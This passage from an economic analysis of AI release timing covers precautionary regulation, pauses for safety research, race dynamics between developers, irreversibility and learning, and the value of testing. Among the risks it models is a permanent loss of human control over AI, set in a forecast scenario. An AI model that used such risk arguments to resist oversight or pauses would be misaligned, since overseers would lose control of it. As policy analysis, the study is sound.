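Bullock accepts that people who are confident that strict rules would do more good than harm will think the plan too weak, and that libertarians may fear that agencies will use any power they have. The plan also doesn't say when to use the new powers, which have to be used before the harm occurs if the harm is permanent.

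Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, offers a rule for that decision. The regulator should block a technology if the expected cost of wrongly blocking it is small relative to the expected cost of wrongly allowing it, and allow the technology if that relative cost is large. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor, for example by running a limited trial. The width of this middle range depends on how well the available science can distinguish safe technologies from dangerous ones.

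If people don't trust the science at all, the middle range disappears and only the ratio of the two costs matters. In the release example, wrongly blocking the model costs 0.94 a period on average and wrongly allowing it costs 0.54, so a regulator without useful evidence would allow it. If the chance of harm were 12%, the costs would be 0.88 and 1.08, and the regulator would block it. Kaivanto suggests this can explain polarisation, because each group that distrusts the evidence acts on its own estimate of the costs.

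### Pausing to make later models safer

In the 1974 model, a pause gives a planner time to choose better. The model leaves out that a pause can also make the options safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that uses the time for safety research, which makes every later AI system less dangerous even if the laboratory builds exactly the systems it had planned.

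The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the danger comes from having a model of a given ability in use and grows with every month. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger model, however quickly the laboratory makes it. Slowing down adds to the first part and leaves the second unchanged, so a delay without safety research can make matters worse. The value of a month's pause is

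(share of later danger that a month of research removes × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still for the month.

Gan fits the model to judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over the period is 75%. A month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. The laboratory gains most by pausing at the start, when nearly all the danger is still ahead and the current AI is fairly safe. A pause that begins after about month 16 raises the risk, though the cutoff is slightly later if the laboratory moves its other researchers' computers to safety work.

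In this scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with those computers moved to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. But if stronger models made safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learned became useless as models advanced, the best time to pause would be month 9, with a 27% chance of catastrophe compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Neither change alone would shift the best date much.

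Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly danger and a limit on delay. In the scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17 months with every computer on the task. A regulator that allows a year's delay has 30 months in all. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both limits.

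In one plan, the laboratory does only safety research for a year and then follows its original schedule. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the schedule takes an eighth of its computers instead of half, and the rest can continue with safety research. The plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level, and at that level it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including all of the value from the first two years.

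These figures come from a scenario, and the 75% is one group's judgment. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Gan reports the risk and the lost service side by side without converting one into the other, so the model does not show whether the pause is worth the lost service. The model also treats a rival as a fixed limit on delay, although a real rival might respond to the pause.

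The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers timing from the standpoint of people alive today. This makes delay a greater loss, because people who die before the benefits arrive never receive them. According to Gan, Bostrom's model has several phases, and a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. Bostrom also lists ways a pause can backfire. For example, computers keep accumulating during the pause, so development afterwards could be very fast.

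### When a race removes the value of waiting

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race the size of a catastrophe may not slow anyone down. Two players compete to deploy a powerful AI system. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins a prize V. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer a loss D. With π as the chance that it is safe, and a winner who takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

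- for the player who deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other player, −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player deploys first or comes second, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Suppose deployment costs 1, the chance of safety is 90%, and each player would lose 50 in a catastrophe. With a prize of 3, deploying first is worth −3.3 and coming second is worth −5. Both players would rather deploy than be second, although deployment makes them worse off on average. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region", and here it runs from about 1.1 to 6.7. If each player would lose 500 instead, the region would extend to about 57.

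A player who believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its rival's system would be safe only 80% of the time, coming second is worth −10, and it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

The argument assumes that a player who holds back will see the other deploy. If both hold back, each gets 0, which is better than −3.3. Throughout the suicide region, a player who trusts the other to wait should wait too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas the players in the suicide region are already racing. So the race makes waiting worthless if the players expect no restraint from each other, but the size of the catastrophe matters again if they do.

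Tan proposes two remedies. The first makes the player who deploys liable for the harm, but a company cannot pay more than it has, and nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe. The second shares the prize with the loser. In the example with a catastrophe of 50, the region closes when the loser receives about 45% of the prize.

### Evidence about the costs of delay

Anyone who thinks delay has large permanent costs should be able to say which benefits a later release would not recover. Researchers could compare places that received the same AI system at different times and see whether the late ones caught up. A temporary restriction can produce some of this evidence. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2015), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argue that even people who doubt that emissions cause warming have a reason to cut them, because the cut would help show what causes it. Raising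 emissions would also provide evidence, but nobody could undo the increase.

How much a delay threatens a lead depends on how quickly rivals catch up and whether they slow down when the leader does. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On that estimate, ten days of testing would use less than 3% of that year. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a serious objection to a year-long pause but a weak one to another week of tests.

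Records of past moratoriums would show how often temporary rules end on time, and so whether the 15% limit is a real concern. Gan's question about how much danger a month of safety research removes is harder to answer, because nobody has measured it. If the research removes almost none, a pause could raise the risk, and the only argument left for one would be that it helps us learn whether to go ahead at all.

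### When coming news justifies a larger step

The other disagreement is about the theorem. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds when a planner faces an all-or-nothing choice, or when benefits grow in proportion to the scale of the project. In 1980 Larry Epstein gave a condition that covers other cases.

Let x be the size of the first step, such as the number of users who receive a model. Let J be the best average outcome that a planner can reach afterwards, given x and what people then believe about the danger. Better information spreads those beliefs out, making people sometimes more worried and sometimes less, while the average belief stays the same. The choice of x depends on the slope of J, which is how much a slightly larger first step would change that outcome. If the slope is a concave function of beliefs (one that bends downwards), spreading the beliefs lowers its average, and the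 first step should be smaller. If the slope is convex, the first step should be larger. If it is neither, the condition does not determine the direction.

An all-or-nothing release always falls on the cautious side. After release, the developer has no choices left, so its expected later payoff is linear in its beliefs. If it has waited, it can respond to news, so J is convex in its beliefs. The payoff from releasing minus the payoff from waiting is therefore concave, which is the cautious case.

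When a release is gradual, the prospect of learning more can instead justify a larger first release. Suppose a developer gives copies of a model to organisations in two rounds and can never take a copy back. Supplying a share x of the applicants in a round brings a benefit of x − x²/2, because the applicants who gain most are supplied first. After the second round, the model does damage equal to z/2 times the square of the sum of the two shares, where z is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If the developer will learn nothing about z before the second round, it should supply a third of the applicants in each round. If it will learn z by then, it should supply half in the first round, then everyone in the second if z is 0 and nobody if z is 2.

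The prospect of news makes the developer bolder because it can compensate once it learns the damage. Without news, the developer plans for the average damage, z = 1. The slope of J is −(1 + x) multiplied by z/(1 + z), which rises more and more slowly as z grows. The value of z/(1 + z) is one half at the average z, but its average over the two cases is one third, so a larger first round lowers J by less when news is coming. Irreversibility is still present, since the developer would sometimes like to have supplied fewer copies, though it never wants to take any back.

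Climate economists ran into the same problem. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. They then added uncertainty and learning to an existing numerical model and found that, for most of the values they tried, society should cut emissions less now if it expects to learn more about the damage.

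### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked which attitudes to risk make people more cautious when they expect better information. In their model, people consume something that may prove toxic, and the damage depends on how much they have consumed in total. When people expect better information, they expect to manage the danger better, so they worry less about the future and consume more now. But their future also becomes more variable, because their later choices will depend on what they learn, and some people respond by consuming less now.

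The balance depends on two properties of the utility function v, which measures how much people value an outcome. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures dislike of risk. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much people set aside when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues prove that, for small risks and for risks with only two possible outcomes, better information reduces consumption today if P is greater than 2A and increases it if P is less than 2A.

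In a common family of utility functions, a single number γ determines both absolute risk aversion, A = γ/c, and absolute prudence, P = (1 + γ)/c, at consumption c. The condition then becomes γ < 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so they do not settle whether the condition holds.

In one simulation with γ = 0.5, the best information considered reduces consumption today from 10 units to 4. If people also cannot reverse their past consumption, consumption today falls below 2. With γ = 2, better information raises consumption if people can reverse their past consumption. If they cannot, better information sometimes lowers consumption and sometimes raises it. Irreversibility therefore pushes towards caution in these simulations, but its effect can be too weak to make better information lower consumption.

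Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the original result. They argue that the later conditions guarantee caution when they hold, but that caution can still be right when they fail. They also question one of the apparent exceptions, Epstein's example of a firm that must buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price makes some firms buy more machines and others fewer. They reply that flexibility means different things for these firms, because having few machines lets a firm adjust its output more if workers can easily replace machines, while having many does so if they cannot.

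This defence is partly a matter of definition. A firm that buys more machines because news is coming has still made a larger commitment, even if economists call it something else. A developer deciding whether to release less must first work out which release leaves it more room to respond.

Narain and colleagues accept two exceptions. One requires benefits of an unusual shape that they think is rare in practice. The other concerns saving, when people care more about steady consumption from year to year than about the total. They conclude from simulations that the wish for steadiness causes this exception and strong risk aversion does not. This conflicts with the view of Gollier and colleagues that the effect of learning can't be separated from attitudes to risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a simpler test, in which the irreversibility effect holds if information is worth more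 to someone who has kept more flexibility.

For AI, evidence about harm could settle much of this even without agreement about risk aversion. If one capable attacker with one copy could start an epidemic, releasing a model's weights to a few people is nearly as dangerous as releasing them to everyone. The choice is then close to all or nothing, and the 1974 result applies. For harms that grow with use, a developer could count incidents as the number of users rises. If incidents per user stay constant, damage is proportional to scale, and the result is likely to apply again, provided the benefits are proportional too. If incidents per user rise, the case is closer to the two-round example, and the prospect of learning more may justify a larger first release.

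### Testing by degrees

A developer can vary its testing effort day by day, and none of these results directly determines how much testing to do. In the release example, suppose each day of testing catches a fifth of the harmful models that earlier days would have missed. If the release is irreversible and no news is coming, the first day is worth 0.22, and the next four are worth 0.17, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.09. A developer that loses 0.10 per day in staff time and delay should test for four days.

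The prospect of better information never makes the developer test more. If the developer will act on a clean result, the researchers' coming report does not change the value of an extra day of testing, but it does let the developer wait instead. Suppose a day of testing costs 0.13. A developer without researchers should test for three days and gain 0.137 after costs. A developer that expects their report gains 0.14 by waiting, so it should not test at all.

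If the developer can withdraw the release, the report halves the value of each testing day, as it does for a perfect test. The first day is then worth 0.11 and the second 0.09, so if each day costs 0.10, the developer should test for one day instead of four. Later news therefore widens the gap between reversible and irreversible releases by reducing how much testing the reversible one warrants.

Later news also makes testing less valuable when it justifies a larger release. In the two-round example, a perfect test before the first round is worth 0.27 if the developer will learn nothing later, but only 0.10 if it will learn z before the second round.
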